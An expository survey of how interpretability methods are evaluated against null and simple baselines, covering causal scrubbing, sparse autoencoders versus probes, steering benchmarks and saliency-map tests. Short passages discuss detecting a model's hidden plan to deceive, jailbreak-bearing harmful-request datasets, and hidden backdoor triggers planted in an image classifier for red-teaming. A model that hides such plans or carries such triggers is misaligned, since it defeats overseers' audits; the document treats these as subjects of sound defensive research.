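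Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The team first claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The second and third claims described how the heads compute these checks. For the null baseline, the team shuffled the labels at random, which gives a loss of 4.30. The intact model's loss is almost zero.

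| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Ignore the string and always say "26% likely to be balanced" | 0.57 | 87% |

The last row was not in the original results. In the dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced, so a rule that always gives this probability, whatever the string, has a loss of 0.57 and "recovers" 87%. The full hypothesis does far worse than this rule, and claims 1 and 2 together barely beat it. The team later acknowledged this and said the comparison probably belonged in the post.

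They also defended the result by pointing out that the intact model is almost always certain of its answer, and the scrubbed model stays just as certain when it is wrong, which raises this kind of loss sharply. Shuffling the labels also produces confident wrong answers, which is why that null is so much worse than an uninformed guess. If the scrubbed model's confidence were rescaled, its loss would probably fall well below the constant rule's. The accuracy figures give this some support. Under the full hypothesis, the model classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%. So the hypothesis does carry information, but with the constant answer as the null, it recovers only 8 of the 26 points to perfect accuracy, or 31%, much less than "72% recovered" suggests.

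The other test was on induction, the pattern-repeating circuit from the first section. In a two-layer model, on web text where induction was likely to help, the textbook account of the two heads recovered 35% of the loss. The team then revised the account to let the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more first-layer information through, and treat three heads that attend to repeats of the current token as a special case. This raised recovery to 86%. Without the test, a researcher could easily have stopped at the textbook account, because the second head does what it describes, though it also does a good deal more.

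A hypothesis can score high under causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. In the parentheses model, a cruder version of claim 1 that left out the check on the opening parenthesis had already recovered 88%, and the omission couldn't be seen from that score. Some networks also contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, these parts only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can score higher than it should. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

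### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs applied the replacement method to a commercial model. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose features each read the input to one layer's MLP and help predict the outputs of that MLP and those in later layers. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model built from sparse features. In Anthropic's tests, its largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of prompts.

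To study one prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in so that the output matches the model's exactly, then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Some nodes in the graph therefore stand for whatever the transcoder missed. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team had tried.

These two shares measure different things, and neither is the share of loss recovered. The first is a strict test of the dictionary, but two models can agree on the top token and differ on everything else, and many next tokens are easy to guess. The second is the researchers' own judgment of prompts they chose. Teams rarely publish such a figure, and it is more useful to readers than a gallery of successful graphs. But someone who needs to know why a model gave a particular answer can expect to learn nothing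 in most cases, and even a satisfying graph covers only part of the mechanism the model used on that prompt.

### The dispute over 99%

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argued that the field had little to offer AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop causal scrubbing, partly agreed in the comments. He criticised mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithms from its parts upwards. He wrote that explanations typically left models with performance "worse than that of much, much tinier models", even though researchers had picked favourable cases to explain.

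Greenblatt also described what success would look like. Researchers would divide a model into parts, pick one at random, and nearly always explain it so well that a model built from the explanation would match one trained with 90% of the original compute. He thought this meant recovering well over 99% of the loss. The explanation could be up to a thousand times shorter than the model, but for a trillion parameters that is still about 200,000 pages. To show how far the field was from this, he cited work on curve detectors in an image model, which explained about 50% of the loss and, by his guess, well under 10% of what training had put there.

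The argument continued that December in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue in which Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris took the sceptical side against Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-2 small, a tiny model by then, already closes most of the gap between an ablated model's loss and GPT-4's. By their rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of that gap would leave it no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could recover 90% and contain only things that weaker, harmless models have also learned.

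Results from the GPT-4 autoencoder tested this estimate six months later. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the model's performance by this kind of measure, yet the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the compute. The sceptics were therefore right that a small shortfall near 100% can represent a large loss in performance. The match is only approximate because the sceptics used the loss from simple word-pair statistics as their baseline, while Gao and colleagues used the loss with activations set to zero, which is a much worse baseline.

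The claim about much tinier models is harder to check, since most papers don't report a comparison with smaller models. Redwood's own full hypothesis about parentheses did worse than a constant, which is about the smallest possible model. Nanda's best example in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating words from earlier in the text. That description recovered 77% of the head's effect on loss across ordinary text, and a more specific account of the mechanism recovered 30–40%. These percentages cover only one head's contribution, so they can't be converted into an equivalent model size. But even for a head chosen for being understandable, the explanations recovered well under 99%.

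Nanda replied that lost performance may not measure missing understanding. Any swap disturbs a network, even a swap with activations from other inputs, because later parts may rely on heads that partly cancel each other out. The sceptics asked why he blamed the swap when the explanation might simply be wrong. Nanda suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. This would help to show whether the swap or the explanation was at fault, just as rescaling the confidence would for the parentheses model. But it brings back an old difficulty with probes, because a model with enough freedom to retrain could learn what the explanation left out.

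He also thought that GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by getting certain crucial things right rather than being 1% better everywhere. If so, an average over all text is the wrong measure. He proposed measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation accounts for. This is "just a rescaling", as the sceptics said, but it makes failure visible. In the invented example above, if the null were the small model with a loss of 2.8, an explanation that recovered 90% would score zero, and one that recovered 98% would score (2.80 − 2.16) / (2.80 − 2.00), or 80%.

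### Uses that need less

The best-known list of uses that don't require recovering 99% of performance also came from Greenblatt, as Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, noted in the comments. Greenblatt had a doubt about each one. Researchers could explain only the parts of a model that matter for safety, but they might not understand those parts without the others. They could pick tasks where a strong model far outperforms a weak one. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that reached 40% would be impressive, but he expected reaching it to be about as hard as recovering 98% on web text. A lower share might be enough for modest uses, but so might simpler ways of reading a model's internals.

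Marks thought most people in the field were not relying on explaining nearly everything, and he suggested a use for partial explanations. Suppose a model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this", and the two agree on every example that researchers can label. A probe trained on those examples might pick up either. Even a rough idea of what feeds into each feature, such as reasoning about other people, could help researchers choose the right one. He cited earlier work on photos of birds, where researchers worked out roughly which attention heads of an image model dealt with location, removed the ones likely to mislead it, and got a classifier that generalised better without new labels.

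Greenblatt found the idea reasonable but doubted that real models would be so tidy. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear best candidate. He suspected that the bird task was easy enough that the model could still do it with a large part removed. He also asked why choosing among features should work better than training a probe and then examining what it connects to. Marks said his own view depended partly on whether the probe approach would work. The bird result shows that partial understanding can be useful in at least one case, which is all Marks's argument strictly needs, but it is little evidence about harder cases.

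Others in the thread disagreed about whether 99% was attainable. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, observed that circuit-finding methods reach it only by including a large fraction of the model, so the circuit no longer simplifies anything. He guessed that this is because the networks really are messy, and he was not convinced that useful work requires 99%. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, blamed primitive methods and wanted people to keep studying what an explanation misses until little is left unexplained. He accepted 99% as a working rule but applied it to a narrower kind of finding, that a small set of variables almost fully determines some others. Such a finding can be valuable long before anyone can explain the whole model.

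The two sides of the dialogue nearly agreed that to show a model has no hidden plan to deceive, researchers would need to account for almost everything in it, because the plan could be in whatever they hadn't explained. Nanda put the requirement at around 99.9%. The sceptics doubted that even a complete list of human-readable parts would be enough, since the parts might interact in ways nobody foresaw. But finding a plan that does exist could be much easier. An explanation that covers a small share of a model could lead researchers to an input that makes it misbehave, and they could then confirm the misbehaviour by running the model on that input.

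Charbel-Raphaël has since moved somewhat towards the optimists. In a later review of his post, he wrote that SAEs had worked better than he expected, but that an SAE capturing 65% of the variance would still yield a very poor model. Variance is only a loose guide to model performance, since Gao and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs can have the same reconstruction error but damage the model's predictions by different amounts. The split persists in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which lists "ambitious" interpretability, aimed at complete understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability, aimed at progress on specific safety tasks, as separate research orientations. Loss recovered is a sensible measure for ambitious work, while the relevant comparison for pragmatic work is with whatever else could do the same task.

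## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared SAEs with other SAEs. At least eight designs appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, and researchers ranked them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. A design could lead that ranking without being useful for any task. In 2025, several teams instead compared SAEs with the simplest alternatives on tasks that are useful in their own right, such as spotting harmful requests, and the SAEs usually did worse.

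### 113 yes-or-no questions

The usual rival is a linear probe, the simplest of the probes from the first section. It multiplies every number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into the probability that the text has some property:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit a set of labelled texts. This takes little data and almost no compute.

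In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used activations from the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. For the SAE version, they passed each activation through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. They expected this to help when data were scarce or unreliable, because if features correspond to concepts, a probe needs only a few of them and is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

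The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. To compare the methods, they imagined a practitioner who already has five ordinary kinds of classifier, including the linear probe. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the one that does best on validation data, and the researchers score it on fresh test data. They measured how much the practitioner gained from adding SAE probes to the options, which is a form of uplift. This design prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

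With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and, in a separate experiment, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in these tests, but the average score still didn't improve. SAE probes also had no advantage over a linear probe when the researchers randomly flipped up to half the labels.

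SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Newer SAE designs hardly changed this. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from all eight designs. Probes from newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Over more than a year, SAEs had improved when compared with one another, but this made little measurable difference to probing.

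### What happened when the baselines improved

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used only one dataset, and their SAE probes drew on the whole text by taking each feature's highest activation at any token, which is called max-pooling. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% without pooling.

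That looks like a success for SAEs, but the pooled SAE probes used every token and the baselines only the last one. The Anthropic team had pooled its baseline too, by taking the highest value of each number in the activation. This works poorly, since a single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline better suited to raw activations:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}} .$$

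Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the direction the probe detects, and $q$ determines each token's weight. Training finds both $v$ and $q$. Once the researchers allowed pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%, a drop of six or seven wins across 60 datasets. The drop came from better baselines rather than worse SAE probes.

The team had this experience repeatedly. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They added that they had wanted SAEs to win.

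### Detecting harmful intent

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one task with a direct safety use, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless requests looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were absent from training.

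A linear probe got an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The best single SAE feature was clearly worse, though sometimes close. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but lost more accuracy on the new jailbreaks than the linear probe did. The team had expected the opposite because they thought a few clean concepts would carry over to new situations better than a mixture of everything in the activation.

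The team suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on real conversations. This closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the SAEs discard some of the information needed to generalise.

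An SAE probe with an AUROC slightly below 0.999 is good by most absolute standards, but it loses here because a much simpler method is nearly perfect. Together with other negative results of the time, this led Smith and colleagues to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. They could not tell whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few basic concepts, or whether their SAEs had failed to learn those concepts.

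### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that a chosen concept appears in the text. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's list of SAE feature labels, so each one supposedly had its own feature. There were 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

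Besides linear probes, they tested an even simpler method called difference-in-means. It averages the activations of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

$$w = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} .$$

To detect the concept in a new activation $h$, researchers compute $h \cdot w$. To steer, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. An SAE feature can steer in the same way, with its dictionary entry in place of $w$. Prompting does not use the activations directly. For detection, researchers ask a language model how strongly the concept is present. For steering, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

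A language model gave every steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
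|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

The SAE did worse at detection mainly because its feature was chosen without the training examples. The researchers first used the feature whose Neuronpedia label matched the concept, which scored 0.695. They then used the training examples to pick the feature that best separated the two classes, which scored 0.917 and closed 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. But a classifier that only counts words, without access to the model's internals, scored 0.914. It benefits from the habits of the language model that wrote the examples, which real text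 might not share. Even so, on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect classifier is 100%, word counting reaches 83% and difference-in-means, the benchmark's best detection method, reaches 88%. Most of the best method's improvement over guessing was therefore possible without access to the model's internals.

Using labelled examples to pick the feature didn't improve steering, and the score fell slightly. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so a direction that tracks a concept evidently doesn't always make the model write about it. Difference-in-means beat the SAE by only 0.074 points on average and won on about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half a win. Both were far behind prompting, which scored about four times as high as difference-in-means. A study that compared only methods that add a direction to the activations would have left out prompting,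 and could have presented difference-in-means as a clear improvement over SAEs.

Wu and colleagues warned that the SAEs' poor results were partly due to the labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn the right concept from the examples.

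### A rival that needs no dictionary

Linear probes are trained on labels and SAEs are not, so one could argue that comparing them is unfair to SAEs. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a comparison to which this objection doesn't apply.

In one half of the benchmark, researchers propose a variable that the model's algorithm should contain, and a method has to find which part of an activation stores it. In a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box, for example, the variable might be the position of the right answer. As in Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-2's neurons, the researchers take the part that is supposed to hold the variable from a second question, where the right answer is in a different position, and copy it into the first. They then check whether the model's answer changes to match.

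The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled pairs of inputs to learn directions that have the right effect when copied. Its training objective is almost exactly what the benchmark measures, so its win isn't surprising. The more informative result is that SAE features did no better than neurons, which they were meant to improve on and which need no extra training. But the test covered only simple variables that the researchers had named in advance, so it doesn't settle whether SAE features are better units than neurons in general.

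The other half of MIB compares ways to find circuits. It scores a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ by its faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component knocked out. This is a normalised score, with the fully ablated network as the null. Since a large circuit can score well just by including most of the network, Mueller and colleagues measured $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and used the area under the resulting curve. A companion measure uses the area between the curve and $f = 1$, so it also penalises circuits that exceed the full model's preference.

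Methods that estimate each connection's importance, or learn which connections to keep, did best on these measures. The team took the clear differences between methods as evidence of progress in the field. But nobody knows the best attainable score on either measure in a real network, so the ranking doesn't show how close the best methods come to it. The team also trained a model to implement a circuit they had chosen, so that they would have one case with a known answer.

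### Choosing better features

Later work improved the SAEs' steering results, mostly by choosing features differently. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored features for two roles: responding to certain words in the input, and pushing the model to write certain words. They found that features that play the second role steer much better. Features that only respond to a concept steer poorly even when they look relevant, which fits AxBench's finding that better detection did not bring better steering.

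Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the assumption behind steering with SAEs, that features people can understand are also good for controlling a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each an interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. They then computed Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite order. It was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

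They then proposed their own way to choose features. It amplifies one feature, looks at the probabilities $p_j$ of the $k$ likeliest next tokens, and measures how much this quantity changes:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j .$$

Features that cause the largest change, in either direction, are the candidates for steering. Selecting features this way raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the selection method of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer correlated with steering. This weakens one reason to steer with an SAE rather than with difference-in-means, since the features that steer best are not especially likely to be ones a person can understand.

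A 52.5% gain is large in relative terms, but applied to the SAEs' AxBench score of 0.165, it would give only 0.25, about the same as difference-in-means and far below prompting's 0.894. The more recent *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best option. Features that point in a similar direction to a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection may help. That approach would require a probe as well as an SAE.

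*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the most direct reply to AxBench, and its subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the best 50 matches. Steering with these features still did worse than prompting, though on several forums it scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

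The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because the LoRA scores came from AxBench's original concepts and the SAE scores came from popular tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so the tags were probably easier. But easier concepts don't fully explain the SAE scores. When rated on whether the concept appears in the text, SAEs scored nearly as well as prompting with the new labels, but much worse than prompting with Neuronpedia's labels. This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that bad labels had held the SAEs back. However, the method now needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

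### What makes a rival fair

A comparison is fair only if both methods do the same task with the same information and equal tuning effort. Several of these studies did not meet one of these conditions, sometimes in the SAEs' favour and sometimes against them.

Whether two methods do the same task depends on what the user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train chat models to follow prompts. The unfairness matters to a researcher checking whether a feature is correctly labeled "baseball", because activating the feature and seeing baseball appear in the output is evidence for the label that no prompt can provide. Someone who only wants a chatbot to talk about baseball can ignore it, since a prompt does the job better.

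Methods given the same number of labels can still have different information. The pooled SAE probes used activations from the whole text, while the last-token baselines used only those from the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a more extreme case. One method uses an SAE to correct answers that distracting documents have made wrong, but it adjusts the features towards a correct answer that the researchers supply. Its success rate is therefore not comparable with that of a system that has to find the answer itself.

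Effort is the hardest condition to check, because researchers tend to put more work into the method they are presenting. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each baseline and called equal effort on baselines a main takeaway. Smith and colleagues made a similar effort with the SAEs by retraining them on chat data.

Even a large gap can be hard to interpret if these conditions differ. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when computed on ordinary activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE features, but the two versions used different layers, partly because SAEs were not available for all of them. The result is a good reason to choose the ordinary-activation version today, but it doesn't show that the SAE's features caused the lower score. To find out, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose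 testing several dictionaries with the same methods of choosing features and the same rules for when to intervene. They would compare these with probes and directions from ordinary activations, using equal labels and tuning.

### Finding what nobody looked for

The strongest defence of SAEs is that these studies tested them on the wrong task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse when the researcher already knows the concept. They argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as an unexpected bias in a model or a new predictor of a disease. A supervised probe can't discover these, because someone has to name the concept before labelling any examples.

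Some of the evidence comes from the teams that reported negative results. Before training their final probes, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated harmful from harmless requests. One of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed this and other quirks in the data, which presumably also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a feature for full stops separated the classes because the AI text was more likely to end with one.

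Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether they could have found such flaws without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The probe picked out many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA, the grammar dataset from the first section, although the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on those sentences. But by then they already knew what the flaws were. Smith and colleagues said they might never have noticed the question marks with linear probing alone. An SAE also represents the differences between two datasets as many separate features, while a probe combines them into one direction, so a researcher using a probe may see the largest flaw and miss the rest.

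Making discoveries with an SAE depends on feature labels, which are often wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature identified Italian topics with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it. Some of the discoveries are about the data rather than the model. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on one model can expose flaws in a dataset meant for another, which is useful but doesn't explain how either model works.

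Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who know what they want to predict to start with a well-tuned probe. They find SAEs more compelling when one dictionary can serve many questions, when it helps with discovery, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in cost or precision. A fair test of discovery would give two groups the same model or dataset, with a flaw they don't know about, and give only one group an SAE. The other group could use probes, read examples by hand or ask a language model to look for patterns. Auditing games have this form when some investigators work without the SAE.

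## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders against random substitutes

An interpretability method may still be useful if it loses to a linear probe, for instance where nobody has the labels to train a probe. But it has little to offer if it does no better than random numbers, even if it beats every other method of its kind. Checking this requires a null baseline, which many rankings of interpretability methods don't include. When researchers added a null baseline to the comparison of saliency maps, most of the popular methods failed to beat it. A similar check on sparse autoencoders in 2026 gave a less clear result.

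### How saliency maps work

Saliency maps are the importance maps from the first section. The simplest is the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score for a class. Gradient maps tend to look like scattered noise, so researchers devised variants. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient $\nabla S$ over a series of images that fade in from a baseline $x_0$, usually a black image. It then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference $\delta$ between the image and the baseline:

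$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = \delta \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_0 + t\,\delta) \, dt , \qquad \delta = x - x_0 .$$

Guided Backpropagation traces the gradient back through the network and discards negative values along the way. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the same image.

Saliency methods give different maps for the same image, and nobody knows which one is right. Researchers often judged the methods by whether the highlighted pixels looked sensible, for example whether they outlined a bird when the network had answered "bird".

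### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set, but it can only guess on new images. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

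The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird was still visible in the map because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product outlines the digit whatever the gradient is.

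Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl},$$

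where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, $a$ is the same at every position, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network looked at the bird.

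These tests can only rule methods out. A saliency map that changes when the model's weights change may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Removing the important pixels

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much worse the network does. But the network has never seen images with holes in them, so its accuracy may drop because the images look strange rather than because they have lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured the new networks' accuracy.

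They first tried it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which mattered. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first. As inputs were removed in that order, accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but held steady with retraining until all 12 were gone.

The null baseline, deleting pixels at random, did surprisingly little damage. With 90% of the pixels gone, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 76.7% for intact photos. A saliency map beats this baseline only if deleting the pixels it marks as most important lowers accuracy further than random deletion does.

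Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets and trained five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad averages 15 maps, so it takes about 15 times as much computation, but it did worse than a single map. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly did better than random deletion. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

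| Method | Map after the weights are made random | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | No better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | No better than random |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | No better than random |
| GradCAM | Changes | Not in the 2019 test |

The gradient passed the first test and failed the second, so its maps depend on the network but don't identify the pixels that matter most for classifying the images. Without the random ranking and the two variants of SmoothGrad, the 2019 study could still have ranked the remaining methods and identified the best one.

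One limit of ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one the map was meant to explain, and it can learn to use information that the original ignored. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, deleting one group doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that group. ROAR may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation caused no drop in accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while GradCAM and several newer methods did find important pixels. But smoothing the maps of one of those newer methods raised its score to about the level of the best methods. A retrained network can probably fill in isolated gaps from neighbouring pixels more easily than it can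 replace a whole missing patch. A bias towards smooth maps doesn't explain why some methods only matched random deletion, though, because randomly chosen pixels are at least as scattered as theirs.

### A planted trigger and a blank image

Researchers who don't know what a correct explanation looks like can create a known one by planting a fault in a model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to respond to hidden triggers. For example, a smiley sticker anywhere in a photo made it answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. When the sticker causes the answer, a good saliency map should highlight the sticker. The team ran 16 saliency methods from a standard software library on images that contained triggers.

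In an early version of the analysis, the team scored each map by its average distance from the trigger's true footprint, which is 1 on the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually scored better than an edge detector. But all except one, a fairly simple method from 2013, almost always scored worse than a blank map that was 0 everywhere.

A saliency map can lose to a blank map and still be useful. The trigger patches were 64 pixels square in images 224 pixels square, about 8% of the area. A blank map is wrong only on those pixels, so its average error is 0.082. A map that marks the whole trigger with a 1 but also gives half of the other pixels a faint 0.2 has an average error of 0.092, so it loses, although anyone who looked at it would see the trigger at once. Yet the blank map is also very easy to beat in another way, since a map that marks a single pixel of the trigger and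 nothing else has a lower error. The result is a good reason to doubt the distance score as well as the methods.

The published version instead scored maps by their correlation with the footprint. The imaginary map above would score 0.93. A blank map can't serve as the null here because its values never vary, which leaves the correlation undefined. The edge detector can be used as the null, and most methods struggled to beat it on this measure. So whether saliency methods beat an edge detector at finding a planted trigger depended on how the team scored the maps.

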